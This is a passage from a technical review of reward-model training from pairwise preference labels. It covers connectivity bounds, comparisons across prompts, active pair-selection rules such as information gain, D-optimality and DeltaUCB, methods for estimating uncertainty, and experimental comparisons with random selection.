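where c lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best answer to a prompt is rarely close to a tie with another. With s = 2 and ten input dimensions, halving this term takes about two million times as many labels if c = 0, but only 128 times as many as c approaches 1. The improvement comes from the clarity of the preferences, so it applies to other ways of fitting the reward too. ("Do reward gaps predict how often people agree?" considers whether a reward model needs more than the right order.)

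### Connectivity when outputs share features

For separate values, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian shows how well the labels tie the outputs together. That measure doesn't suit a feature-based model, in which labels can carry information between two outputs that no chain of comparisons connects. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proposes a measure that depends on the model as well as on the labelled pairs. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and calculate this ratio:

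The numerator of the ratio is the average squared difference between f's gap and g's gap on the labelled pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g among test outputs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

The generalised connectivity, λ_conn, is the smallest value that the ratio can take. If it is near zero, two reward functions can almost agree on the labelled pairs but disagree about the test outputs, and we can't tell from the labels which one is right. λ_conn depends on the test outputs, so the same labels can give good connectivity for ordinary answers and poor connectivity for the unusual answers that a policy may produce later in training.

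Suppose a model gives each of N outputs to one prompt its own separate value, and every output is equally likely in the test. Then λ_conn is N times the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, divided by the number of labels. For the ten-output designs with 45 labels, λ_conn is 0.11 for the chain, 1.1 for the star and 2.2 for all pairs. It would be zero if each of the ten outputs appeared in only one comparison.

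For a linear model, λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2).

Σ_P is the average of (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ over the labelled pairs, and Σ_Q is the covariance of the test outputs' features after subtracting each prompt's average. The eigenvalue is small if the test outputs vary in some direction in which the two outputs of a labelled pair hardly differ. In the special case where every output has one feature of its own, Σ_P is the Laplacian divided by the number of labels.

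In the example with sources and length, λ_conn is 0.76 if the test outputs are spread evenly over the four kinds of answer, even though no answer appears twice. If all sixteen labels compared short answers with and without a source, λ_conn would be zero, because no label would give any information about length. If the labels were spread evenly over the six possible pairings of the four kinds, λ_conn would rise to 2.7.

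The average squared error of the estimated gaps is at most a constant times a complexity term divided by λ_conn. The complexity term grows as the model becomes more flexible and shrinks as the number of labels increases. The constant grows quickly with the range of rewards, as it does in the bound for separate values.

The paper derives a second bound for accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted model puts in the right order. A pair keeps its order if the error in its gap is smaller than the gap itself. For any k above zero, this gives

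accuracy ≥ P(true gap is at least k) − D · complexity / (k² λ_conn),

where D is a constant and the size of the gap counts, whichever output is better. The size of the true gap is called the margin. Suppose 90 per cent of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 70 per cent have a margin of at least 1, and D · complexity / λ_conn is 0.05. Setting k = 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of 0.90 − 0.20 = 70 per cent, and setting k = 1 guarantees 65 per cent. Halving the connectivity lowers these guarantees to 50 and 60 per cent.

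### Tests on simulated labels

The same researchers tested margin and connectivity on 16 items that served as both prompts and answers, each described by 128 random numbers. A small neural network set the true rewards, all between −1 and 1, and a second network of the same design learned from simulated labels.

One experiment tested the effect of margin by replacing the true rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. The learning network then ordered more pairs correctly. The improvement was greatest among the pairs whose rewards had been closest, and it shrank as the number of labels grew.

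Next they kept the rewards fixed and varied how often the losing answers came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. They estimated λ_conn by training two more networks to minimize the ratio. Connectivity was low when almost all the losing answers came from the same end. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

The paper explains this asymmetry by saying that λ_conn describes the worst case, and the true reward may not be among the functions that are hard to learn. That would explain good accuracy at low connectivity, but the opposite happened. The accuracy bound suggests a simpler explanation, that small margins or too few labels can make the order wrong even when connectivity is high.

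A third experiment supports this. The researchers multiplied the true rewards by different factors, then chose the distribution of losing answers that maximised connectivity. Connectivity was higher in every case than when losers were drawn evenly, but accuracy improved only when the factor was large and the margins between rewards were therefore wide.

With 16 prompts and 16 answers, there are only 1,920 possible comparisons, so these experiments are far less sparse than a real preference dataset. The theory is also hard to apply because developers don't know the true margins. The paper's method for choosing better pairs starts from the true rewards, which developers are trying to learn from the labels.

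### Comparing answers to different prompts

A feature-based reward model can learn from comparisons between outputs that answer different prompts. Such comparisons would also determine the constant that could otherwise be added separately to each prompt's rewards. Sun and colleagues argue in the full version of their paper that cross-prompt comparisons produce more accurate labels.

They assume that an annotator picks the better output with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the size of the true gap and β is the annotator's sensitivity to it. If the gaps follow a Gaussian distribution, the share of correct labels depends only on how widely they spread. It is 67.5 per cent if the gap multiplied by β has a variance of 1, 72.5 per cent at a variance of 2, 77.8 per cent at 4 and 84.3 per cent at 10. (The paper lists these as variances of the individual values, but its formula gives these percentages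 only if they are variances of the gap, which is twice as large.)

Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in value than answers to the same prompt, because some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose β is 1 and the values of answers to each prompt have a variance of 1. The gap between two answers to the same prompt then has a variance of 2, and 72.5 per cent of labels are correct. If the prompts' average values have a variance of 4, the gap between answers to two different prompts has a variance of 10, and 84.3 per cent are correct.

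The theorem also covers non-Gaussian values, as long as the values for every prompt follow a distribution of the same symmetric, single-peaked shape. The centre and width may differ between prompts. The theorem also assumes that the annotator's accuracy rises with the gap between the two outputs' values, but at a decreasing rate. Under these conditions, a label on a random pair from different prompts is, on average, at least as likely to be correct as a label on a pair from the same prompt.

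Labels that are more often correct are not always more useful. Labels on very unequal outputs are nearly always correct but carry little information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare them to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Similarly, a developer choosing the best of several answers to one prompt gains little from learning that another prompt tends to get better answers.

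The Fisher information shows where the balance lies. In a linear model, each label contributes

p(1 − p) · (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ,

where p is the probability that A wins. Moving two outputs further apart in the same direction increases the feature difference but reduces p(1 − p). The information about the weights in that direction peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better output wins 92 per cent of the time. Comparing across prompts should therefore help most if answers to the same prompt are very similar.

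The experiments by Sun and colleagues fit this prediction. The researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF and generated answers with six language models. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, with noise added to make 28 to 30 per cent of them wrong. They trained a small network on 40,000 labelled pairs, which either shared a prompt or were drawn at random from the whole dataset. They then used the network to choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and scored its choices with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The network trained on comparisons across prompts made better choices. The test only ranks answers to the same prompt, so the benefit was not limited to learning which prompts attract better answers.

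They also varied how similar the same-prompt answers were. For each prompt, they ranked ten answers and compared either the two in the middle or the best with the worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. With the best and worst answers, comparing across prompts made little difference and did no clear harm. Random same-prompt pairs differed about as little as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets are closer to the case where cross-prompt labels help.

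The main weakness of this evidence is that no people took part. A reward model scores every answer on one scale, so it can compare a poem with an answer about the South African president as easily as it compares two poems. People may find such a comparison odd and judge it by different rules, with one annotator rewarding the harder task and another the more important subject. This would lower β for comparisons across prompts. In the example above, the advantage disappears if β falls from 1 to 0.45, because the variance of β times the gap drops from 10 to 2. Sun and colleagues didn't measure β for people on such pairs. One possible compromise is to compare answers to similar questions. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that does this, though it trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

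## Which pair should be labelled next?

A random regular graph fixes every comparison before the first label arrives. Active selection instead uses the labels collected so far to decide which pairs to label next. Shen and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels collected so far, starting with a small initial set.
2. Gather a pool of candidate pairs that nobody has labelled.
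3. Use the fitted model to score the candidates.
4. Send the highest-scoring batch to annotators.
5. Add the new labels to the dataset and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

In the version for chatbot answers, each round draws 500 prompts with ten answers each. That gives 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in all, and a random 20,000 of these form the pool. A batch contains between 125 and 1,000 pairs. The reward model is a small network on fixed embeddings, so refitting it to 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, far less time than people need to label the next batch.

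The selection rules differ in how they score the candidates in step 3.

### Scores that need only the fitted values

The simplest rule picks the pairs whose outcome the model finds hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that A beats B, the predictive entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the entropy of a pair's label is 1 bit when the predicted rewards are equal (p = 0.5), 0.53 bits when they differ by 2, and 0.06 bits when they differ by 5. Labelling the pairs with the highest entropy therefore means labelling those closest to a predicted tie.

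Entropy is 1 bit whenever the prediction is 0.5, so it can't distinguish between two possible causes. The labels may have shown that A and B are about equally good, in which case another label would add little information. Or the model may have no relevant data, in which case a label could add a lot.

The opposite rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap, |r_A − r_B|, so it compares the outputs the model ranks best with those it ranks worst. Muldrew and colleagues used both quantities in a 2024 method for language models. Shen and colleagues explain that similar rules are common in searches for good examples, where finding them matters more than classifying everything correctly. A reward model used mainly to pick the best answer has a similar purpose. Most labels will match the model's predictions, but an unexpected one would expose a large error at the top of the scale, where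 accuracy matters most.

### Disagreement and information gain

To separate the two kinds of tie, a rule needs to know how sure the model is of its own prediction. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, called an ensemble, and had each one predict the winner of every candidate pair. They then chose the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance. If p_m is the prediction of member m, the score is

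disagreement = variance of p_m across the ensemble.

If every member predicts 0.5, the score is zero. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the score is 0.16. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information each query would provide.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, had already worked out a score based on information. Their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), starts from the posterior, which is the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible given the labels. It selects the pair whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution most. Computing this directly is hard for a model with many parameters, but the same quantity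 can be written in terms of the label:

information gain = H(average of p_m) − average of H(p_m),

where the averages run over models drawn from the posterior. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the part that would remain even if the parameters were known, because people's choices are noisy. As Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) point out in *BatchBALD*, a high score requires the first term to be high and the second to be low. The models must be confident individually but contradict each other. When half the models predict 0.9 and half 0.1, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. When they all predict 0.5, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

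Disagreement and information gain can rank pairs differently. Suppose two models predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one pair, and 0.79 and 0.99 for another. The predictions have a variance of 0.01 for both pairs, but the information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. In the second pair, the less favoured option has a 21 per cent chance of winning under one model and a 1 per cent chance under the other, so if it won, that would be strong evidence against the model that predicted 0.99.

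Let v be the posterior variance of the reward gap. When the posterior is narrow, disagreement is about [p(1 − p)]² v, while information gain is proportional to p(1 − p) v. Both scores rise with v and fall as p approaches 0 or 1, but disagreement falls faster, so it favours near-ties more.

### D-optimality

Statisticians who plan experiments usually start from the Fisher information, which for a linear model is the sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over the labels, with d for the feature difference. This sum is a matrix, but a selection rule needs a single number to maximise. D-optimality uses the determinant:

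score of a batch = det( M + sum over the batch of p(1 − p) d dᵀ ),

where M is the information from earlier labels. Shen and colleagues call this the past-aware version. They also test one that leaves out M and scores each batch on its own.

The determinant measures how tightly the labels confine all the weights together. The larger it is, the smaller the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. For a single pair, the determinant grows by a factor of

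1 + p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d.

The term dᵀM⁻¹d is the variance of the reward gap (v in the formulas above), so a D-optimal pair has an uncertain gap and an outcome that is not too one-sided. The D-optimal score is almost the same as information gain because the entropy of a Gaussian depends on the log determinant of its covariance. If the posterior is Gaussian, maximising the determinant of the information matrix therefore also minimises the posterior entropy.

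Other criteria summarise the same matrix differently. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the weights, and G-optimality minimises the largest variance among a set of predictions. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant because A-optimality requires inverting the matrix and G-optimality requires the developer to specify in advance which outputs matter. A simpler variant, which Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in 2024 for related kinds of preference data, drops p(1 − p) and uses only the features, so it favours pairs that differ a lot, even if the winner is obvious.

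The last layer of a neural reward model is linear in the outputs of the layer before it, even though the whole model isn't linear in its inputs. Shen and colleagues treat those outputs as the features and apply the formulas to them. They retrain the whole network after each batch, which also changes the features. The method works only as well as the features describe what people care about. For example, D-optimality will never select a pair of answers with identical features, even if people would strongly prefer one of them.

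### Three pairs that separate the rules

Take a reward model with two features and fitted weights (0, 1). The labels so far give it an information matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it knows the first weight better than the second. There are three candidate pairs:

| Pair | Feature difference | Predicted gap | Entropy (bits) | Growth of the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
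| A | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | × 1.25 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.53 | × 1.42 |
| C | (0, 5) | 5 | 0.06 | × 1.17 |

Entropy picks A, because the model gives its two outputs equal chances of winning. Labelling A would mostly add information about the first weight, which is already the most precisely estimated. The largest-gap rule picks C, where the model gives the better output a 99.3 per cent chance of winning. D-optimality picks B, which tests the poorly estimated weight without making the outcome nearly certain.

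If the posterior is Gaussian, the gap has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for pair A, mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for B, and mean 5 and standard deviation 5 for C. Averaging over these distributions gives information gains of 0.14, 0.25 and 0.44 bits, so C has the highest information gain. Half the base-2 logarithm of the determinant's growth should approximate these gains, but it gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.11, which is close for A and B but far too low for C.

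This is because D-optimality calculates p(1 − p) from the fitted weights alone, as if they were correct. At those weights, the predicted win rate for C is 99 per cent. But the second weight is so uncertain that the gap has a 16 per cent chance of being negative, and averaging over the posterior lowers the predicted win rate to 83 per cent. Labelling C could therefore reveal a serious mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that optimal-design methods often rely on such local approximations, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep reward models.

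The problem fades as labels accumulate. Multiply the information matrix by 100 and keep the weights the same, and the rules pick as follows:

| Rule | Pick now | Pick with 100 times the information |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A | A |
| Largest gap | C | C |
| Disagreement | C | A |
| Information gain | C | B |
| D-optimality | B | B |

Information gain and D-optimality now select the same pair. The disagreement criterion has switched to pair A because it penalises one-sided outcomes more heavily. The choice between D-optimality and information gain can therefore matter a good deal early in labelling.

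### Choosing a whole batch

Refitting after each label is often impractical with real annotators, so developers choose many pairs at once. Kirsch and colleagues note that applications of BALD usually take the pairs with the highest individual scores, which treats the value of a batch as the sum of its scores. This overstates the value of similar pairs. If the top twenty candidates all test whether annotators like bullet points, the first few labels may answer that question and make the rest redundant. BatchBALD avoids this by measuring the information a batch's labels would provide together.

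The determinant also accounts for overlap between pairs. Suppose the pool in the example contains many pairs like A and many like B. The first B multiplies the determinant by 1.42 and the second by 1.30. A third B would multiply it by 1.23, but an A would still multiply it by 1.25, so the third pick should be an A.

Finding the best batch exactly is out of the question, because there are about 10³²⁸ ways to choose 125 pairs from 20,000. Shen and colleagues use a shortcut based on the gradient. They give every candidate a weight of 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if not, then treat the weights as continuous. Starting from the whole pool, with every weight at 1, they calculate how fast the score would change if each weight changed slightly. For D-optimality, the slope for a candidate is proportional to

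p(1 − p) dᵀ M_pool⁻¹ d,

where M_pool is the information that the entire pool would provide. The batch consists of the candidates with the steepest slopes. This takes one matrix calculation and a sort, which is fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits.

The shortcut loses some of the determinant's protection against duplicates because it ignores which other pairs end up in the batch. Two identical pairs have the same slope, so the batch includes both or neither. A type of pair that is common in the pool gets a lower slope, because M_pool already contains a lot of information about it, but that slope doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Shen and colleagues mention a random version that draws candidates with probabilities based on their slopes, which should spread the batch more widely.

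### Getting every order right

Information gain and D-optimality are criteria for estimating parameters accurately. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that this is the wrong target for predicting the winner of every pair. Suppose the reward gap has a confidence interval of 2 to 8 for one pair and −0.5 to 1 for another. The first pair's winner is already clear, and only the second's is in doubt. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would still label the first pair, because its interval is four times as wide.

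Their greedy rule scores a pair by how much its interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |predicted gap|.

In this example the scores are 3 − 5 = −2 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the rule picks the second pair. A negative score means the order is settled. Entropy also favours small predicted gaps, but it ignores the width of the interval, so it can keep choosing a pair whose gap is already well known.

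With 95 per cent intervals, the rule first picks C from the three candidate pairs A, B and C. C's interval runs from about −5 to 15. With 100 times the information, the rule picks A, the only pair whose order is still undecided. Zhao and Jun prove their results for wider intervals. With 100 distinct pairs and a 5 per cent error rate, the half-width of those intervals is about 6.9 standard errors instead of 1.96.

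They construct a case where the location of the interval matters a great deal. Each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and every gap is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels over all the pairs until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

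A second algorithm chooses whole sets of pairs in rounds. The ideal allocation of labels would minimise the largest ratio of a gap's standard error to the gap itself, but computing it requires the true weights. The algorithm approximates it with the latest estimates and drops pairs once their order is clear. It then collects fresh labels for all the pairs it selected and fits the final model only to these labels, because Zhao and Jun's confidence bound doesn't hold if the labels used in the fit influenced the choice of pairs.

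It is debatable whether ordering every pair correctly is worth this effort. Zhao and Jun object to measuring a reward model only by the answer it ranks first, since a model can find the best of three answers and still put the other two in the wrong order. But under their target, ordering a near-tie correctly matters as much as ordering a pair with a large gap. When the gap is 0.01, finding the better output takes on the order of 10,000 labels, and choosing the worse one would make almost no difference. Their theory also requires every gap to be nonzero.

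### Seeking large gaps on purpose

The labelled pairs can also be used directly to train a policy, with the reward model serving only to find good pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this purpose. Thirty language models answer each prompt, a reward model gives each answer a value with upper and lower bounds, and a selection rule picks two answers for an AI judge to compare.

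Two of their rules follow the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this hypothesis, the difference in quality between the two answers matters more for training than how good either answer is. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other, so a pair of equally good answers does little to move the policy in a consistent direction, even if the label helps estimate the reward model's weights.

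DeltaUCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", selects the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible:

upper bound of the first answer − lower bound of the second.

Suppose answer X has a value of 2 ± 0.5, Y has 0 ± 2, and Z has −1 ± 0.3. The table also includes InfoMax, an older rule that selects the pair whose preference probability has the widest interval.

| Pair | Predicted gap | Largest plausible gap | Width of probability interval |
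|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| X and Z | 3 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

The top pair differs by column: the largest-gap rule picks X and Z, InfoMax picks Y and Z, and DeltaUCB picks X and Y. DeltaUCB thus includes an uncertain answer that could turn out very bad or very good, but pairs it with one that contrasts strongly with it.

Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) does something similar using random draws. It draws a value for each answer from between that answer's bounds and picks the answer with the highest value. It then draws new values and picks the answer with the lowest, drawing again if this is the same answer. In the example, the first pick is X about 97 per cent of the time. The second is Z three times out of four and Y otherwise. Double Thompson Sampling, the older method which DRTS reverses, picks the answer with the highest value both times,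 so it compares two answers that may each be the best.

These bounds apply to single answers, so a rule like InfoMax that combines them can overestimate the uncertainty of a comparison. If two answers differ only by a comma, the gap between their values is almost certainly zero. But if each value is 1 give or take 1, combining the bounds gives a preference probability anywhere between 12 and 88 per cent. Rules that calculate the uncertainty of the gap itself, such as D-optimality, avoid this mistake.

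Other rules mix the aims. *UBP2* (2026), a method for control tasks, ranks pairs of behaviour clips by the mean plus the standard deviation of the predicted preference across an ensemble, so it favours likely wins that are also uncertain. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, first choose a likely best answer by drawing from the posterior. They then choose its rival either at random from the strong candidates or as the answer that makes the preference probability most uncertain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule that looks for prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters the answers by reward gap. ("Does choosing pairs beat picking them at random?" compares the results of these rules.)

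### Choosing the annotator as well

Some annotators' choices follow the reward gap more reliably than others', so a selection rule can choose a pair and an annotator together, as Liu and colleagues describe. The information from one label is β² p(1 − p) d dᵀ, where β is again the annotator's sensitivity to the gap and p = σ(β × gap).

For a predicted tie, doubling an annotator's β quadruples the information, so the most careful annotators should judge the closest pairs. But on a pair with a gap of 5, an annotator with β = 0.5 provides more than twice as much information as one with β = 1, because the more careful annotator almost always picks the better output, while the other makes mistakes at a rate that reveals the size of the gap. Both results assume that the formula is right and β is known. Many methods also assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every subject, which is unlikely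 for someone who judges both poems and medical advice.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The entropy and largest-gap rules need only one fitted model. The other rules need an estimate of the uncertainty in the fitted rewards, which large networks don't provide by default.

**Ensembles.** The most direct method is to train several models from different random starting points and use the standard deviation of their values. Training K full models takes about K times as much compute as training one. For language models, developers usually share one frozen network that turns text into embeddings, and train only a small "head" for each member. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses 100 members this way. For each of 64 prompts, it samples 16 answers, calculates the variance of the predicted preference for each of the 120 pairs, and sends the pair with the highest variance for labelling.

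The standard deviation of an ensemble's values can be large even when its heads agree about every preference, because labels can't fix the constant added to each head's values. If two heads agree about every gap but one gives values 10 points higher, the standard deviation is about 7 for every answer. Melikidze and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that keeps each head's values centred on zero. A second penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point, so that the heads don't all converge on the same solution. Rules that compare predicted preferences, like that of Christiano and colleagues, don't need the first penalty because the constant cancels.

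Ensemble members can also be too similar for their disagreement to show where the ensemble is likely to be wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each member a new random final layer and then fine-tuned the whole network. On a synthetic dataset, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate where its members' predictions agreed than where they didn't.

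**Dropout** lets a single network approximate an ensemble by randomly switching off some of its units for each prediction. This takes only one training run, but researchers dispute how well the spread of its predictions reflects real uncertainty.

**A Gaussian last layer.** The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the best last-layer weights. If z is the embedding of an answer, the uncertainty of the answer's value is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the Fisher information of the labels plus a term for the prior. The method needs only one model, and replacing z with the difference between two embeddings directly gives the uncertainty of the gap between the two answers' values. H can be large. An embedding from the language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 numbers, so H has almost 17 million entries.

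A program also has to recalculate all of H after each refit, because each label's contribution contains the factor p(1 − p), which changes with the weights. Das and colleagues avoid this by dropping the factor, which lets them add each new label to the existing matrix. The shortcut treats a label on a pair whose outcome was nearly certain as if it were as informative as one on a pair whose outcome was uncertain. A last-layer method also treats the embedding as fixed, so it ignores any uncertainty about the features.

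**Subspace filtering.** Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty in all layers, but only along a limited number of directions. They first train the network briefly on a small set of labels and record how its weights move. They then extract the main directions of movement, 200 in most of their experiments, and adjust the network only along these. They represent the uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution over the 200 coordinates. Its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries, compared with 25 million for a matrix covering every weight in a 5,000-weight network.

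When a label arrives, an extended Kalman filter updates this distribution. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate, so the update can be calculated directly. It uses only the newest label, while the other methods in the comparison retrain on all the labels. To calculate the information gain, the program draws 100 sets of coordinates and converts each into a full network.

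On twelve simulated control tasks, this method was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, and more than 40 times as fast as a method that samples last-layer weights by a long random search. But the networks tested had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models. A single Gaussian also suits one annotator better than a crowd whose preferences fall into separate groups.

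Speed matters most when a person is waiting for the next question. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that an ensemble of neural networks couldn't be updated fast enough between queries to human users, so the researchers collected 100 labels from each user in advance and used the selection rules to choose from those.

In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared four of these estimators on language reward models: ensembles of heads, ensembles of small adapters spread through the network, dropout and a Gaussian last layer. They scored each one on how often it was confidently right and penalised it for being confidently wrong. The Gaussian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on training data from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Both of these methods keep the embeddings frozen, and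 they improved considerably when the embeddings came from a network already trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose language model as the starting point, adapters and dropout did better, but they need so much computing power that the researchers tested them only on models of up to four billion parameters.

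## Does choosing pairs beat picking them at random?

To test a selection rule, researchers train the same kind of model twice on the same number of labels, once on pairs the rule chose and once on random pairs. In most tests of reward models, the best rules have beaten random choice by a modest margin, while several others did no better or did worse. Results conflict more sharply when researchers train a policy directly on the labels, with one study finding a large gain and another finding none.

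### Control tasks

Christiano and colleagues ran an early test on simulated robots and Atari games, with a program supplying the labels. They replaced their disagreement rule with random queries and got mixed results. On some tasks, the rule seemed to make performance worse.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared more selection rules and used less perfect labellers, which were programs that imitate human weaknesses. One picks the worse clip by mistake 10 per cent of the time, one chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or call close pairs equal. The researchers tested each rule in ten runs of a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. They measured the trained robot's true reward as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning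 achieved.

Rules that pick pairs by uncertainty (ensemble disagreement and entropy) beat random choice, but coverage rules, which pick pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, did not. This suggests that variety alone adds little when random sampling already provides plenty, but the comparison covers only one task.

Zhou and Biyik tested twelve control tasks with 60 simulated labels each, repeating every experiment with 12 random seeds. They trained reward models with five methods of estimating uncertainty, including their own subspace filter, and measured how well each model predicted held-out comparisons. When information gain chose the pairs, all five methods did at least as well as with random pairs, though not all did better. This was true only of information gain; with disagreement or entropy, at least one method did worse than with random pairs.

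The method of fitting the model also mattered. Even with random pairs, the subspace filter matched or beat the other four methods, including their active versions. A developer with 60 labels might therefore gain as much from a better fitting method as from a better way of choosing pairs.

### Reward models for chatbot answers

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF and answers from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. The paper describes seven selection rules, so the eighth is presumably random choice. A stronger, existing reward model labelled the pairs, and its scores were treated as the truth in the test. The newly trained reward model scored 500 answers to each test prompt. The researchers checked how closely its ranking matched the stronger model's, and how highly the stronger model rated the answer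 that the new model ranked first.

The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures, and their results varied less across five seeds than those of the other rules. They also did better with small batches than with large ones, while batch size had no clear effect on the other rules.

Every rule improved when it could also pair answers to different prompts, and the entropy rule improved the most. This is probably because two nearly tied answers to the same prompt often have similar features, so comparing them gives little information.

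Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule, which picks the pair whose order is least settled, on HH-RLHF's recorded human labels. They trained only a linear layer on frozen embeddings and added labels in batches of 50. In each of 50 runs, they split the data at random into training and test pairs. Models trained on the greedy rule's pairs predicted held-out labels more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimality did well early but improved slowly after that. Choosing the pairs closest to a predicted tie started slowly but ended with accuracy close to the greedy rule's.

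Shen and colleagues found a clear advantage for D-optimality, which this result doesn't show. One difference is that their network relearns its features after every batch, which a linear layer on frozen embeddings can't do. Zhao and Jun offer another explanation, that D-optimality doesn't use the labels it collects. That doesn't quite fit their formula, which weights each pair by the slope of the logistic function at the values currently fitted to those labels.

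Zhao and Jun also tested whether the reward models could pick good answers. For 1,000 new prompts, a language model wrote eight answers each, and each reward model chose one. Two larger reward models then judged the choices. The researchers report

relative improvement = 100 × (greedy rule's score − other rule's score) / (other rule's score − random answer's score).

For example, if a randomly chosen answer scores 0 on average, the other rule's choice scores 2, and the greedy rule's choice scores 2.1, then the improvement is 5 per cent. The greedy rule was ahead of random pair selection and the other four rules with both judges and at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimality was smaller than its lead over most of the other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

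Melikidze and colleagues used the large language model Qwen 3 235B as the judge. For each selection rule, they trained a separate reward model on the chosen pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that checks whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The starting model scored 0.290. The table gives the gain from training on each of four sets of prompts.

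| Rule | UltraFeedback (60,000 prompts) | Skywork (80,000) | Both combined (140,000) | Tulu 3 (272,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.269 | 0.360 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.292 | 0.383 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.309 | 0.348 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 | 0.184 | 0.219 | 0.264 |

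DeltaUCB, which picks the pair with the largest plausible reward gap, beat random choice on all four sets, and Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) beat random choice on three. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice on every set. These last two methods come from research on duelling bandits, in which a program tries to find the best option through pairwise comparisons while wasting few comparisons on bad ones.

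Those two rules did find good answers, but they paired them with other good answers, which teaches a reward model little about what makes an answer bad. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the winners in Double Thompson Sampling's pairs averaged 4.86 and the losers 4.58. The averages were 4.52 and 3.56 for random pairs, and 4.71 and 2.11 for DeltaUCB's pairs.

A large difference in quality between the two answers isn't enough, though. One of the fixed rules in the study always pairs an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family, and labels the large model's answer the winner. The winners averaged 1.6 points more than the losers, yet the reward model gained only 0.100 on the UltraFeedback prompts, the worst result. The answers in InfoMax's pairs were closer in quality than those in random pairs, but InfoMax still beat random choice on three of the four sets.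 Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than contrast for reward models.

### How reliable is the lead?

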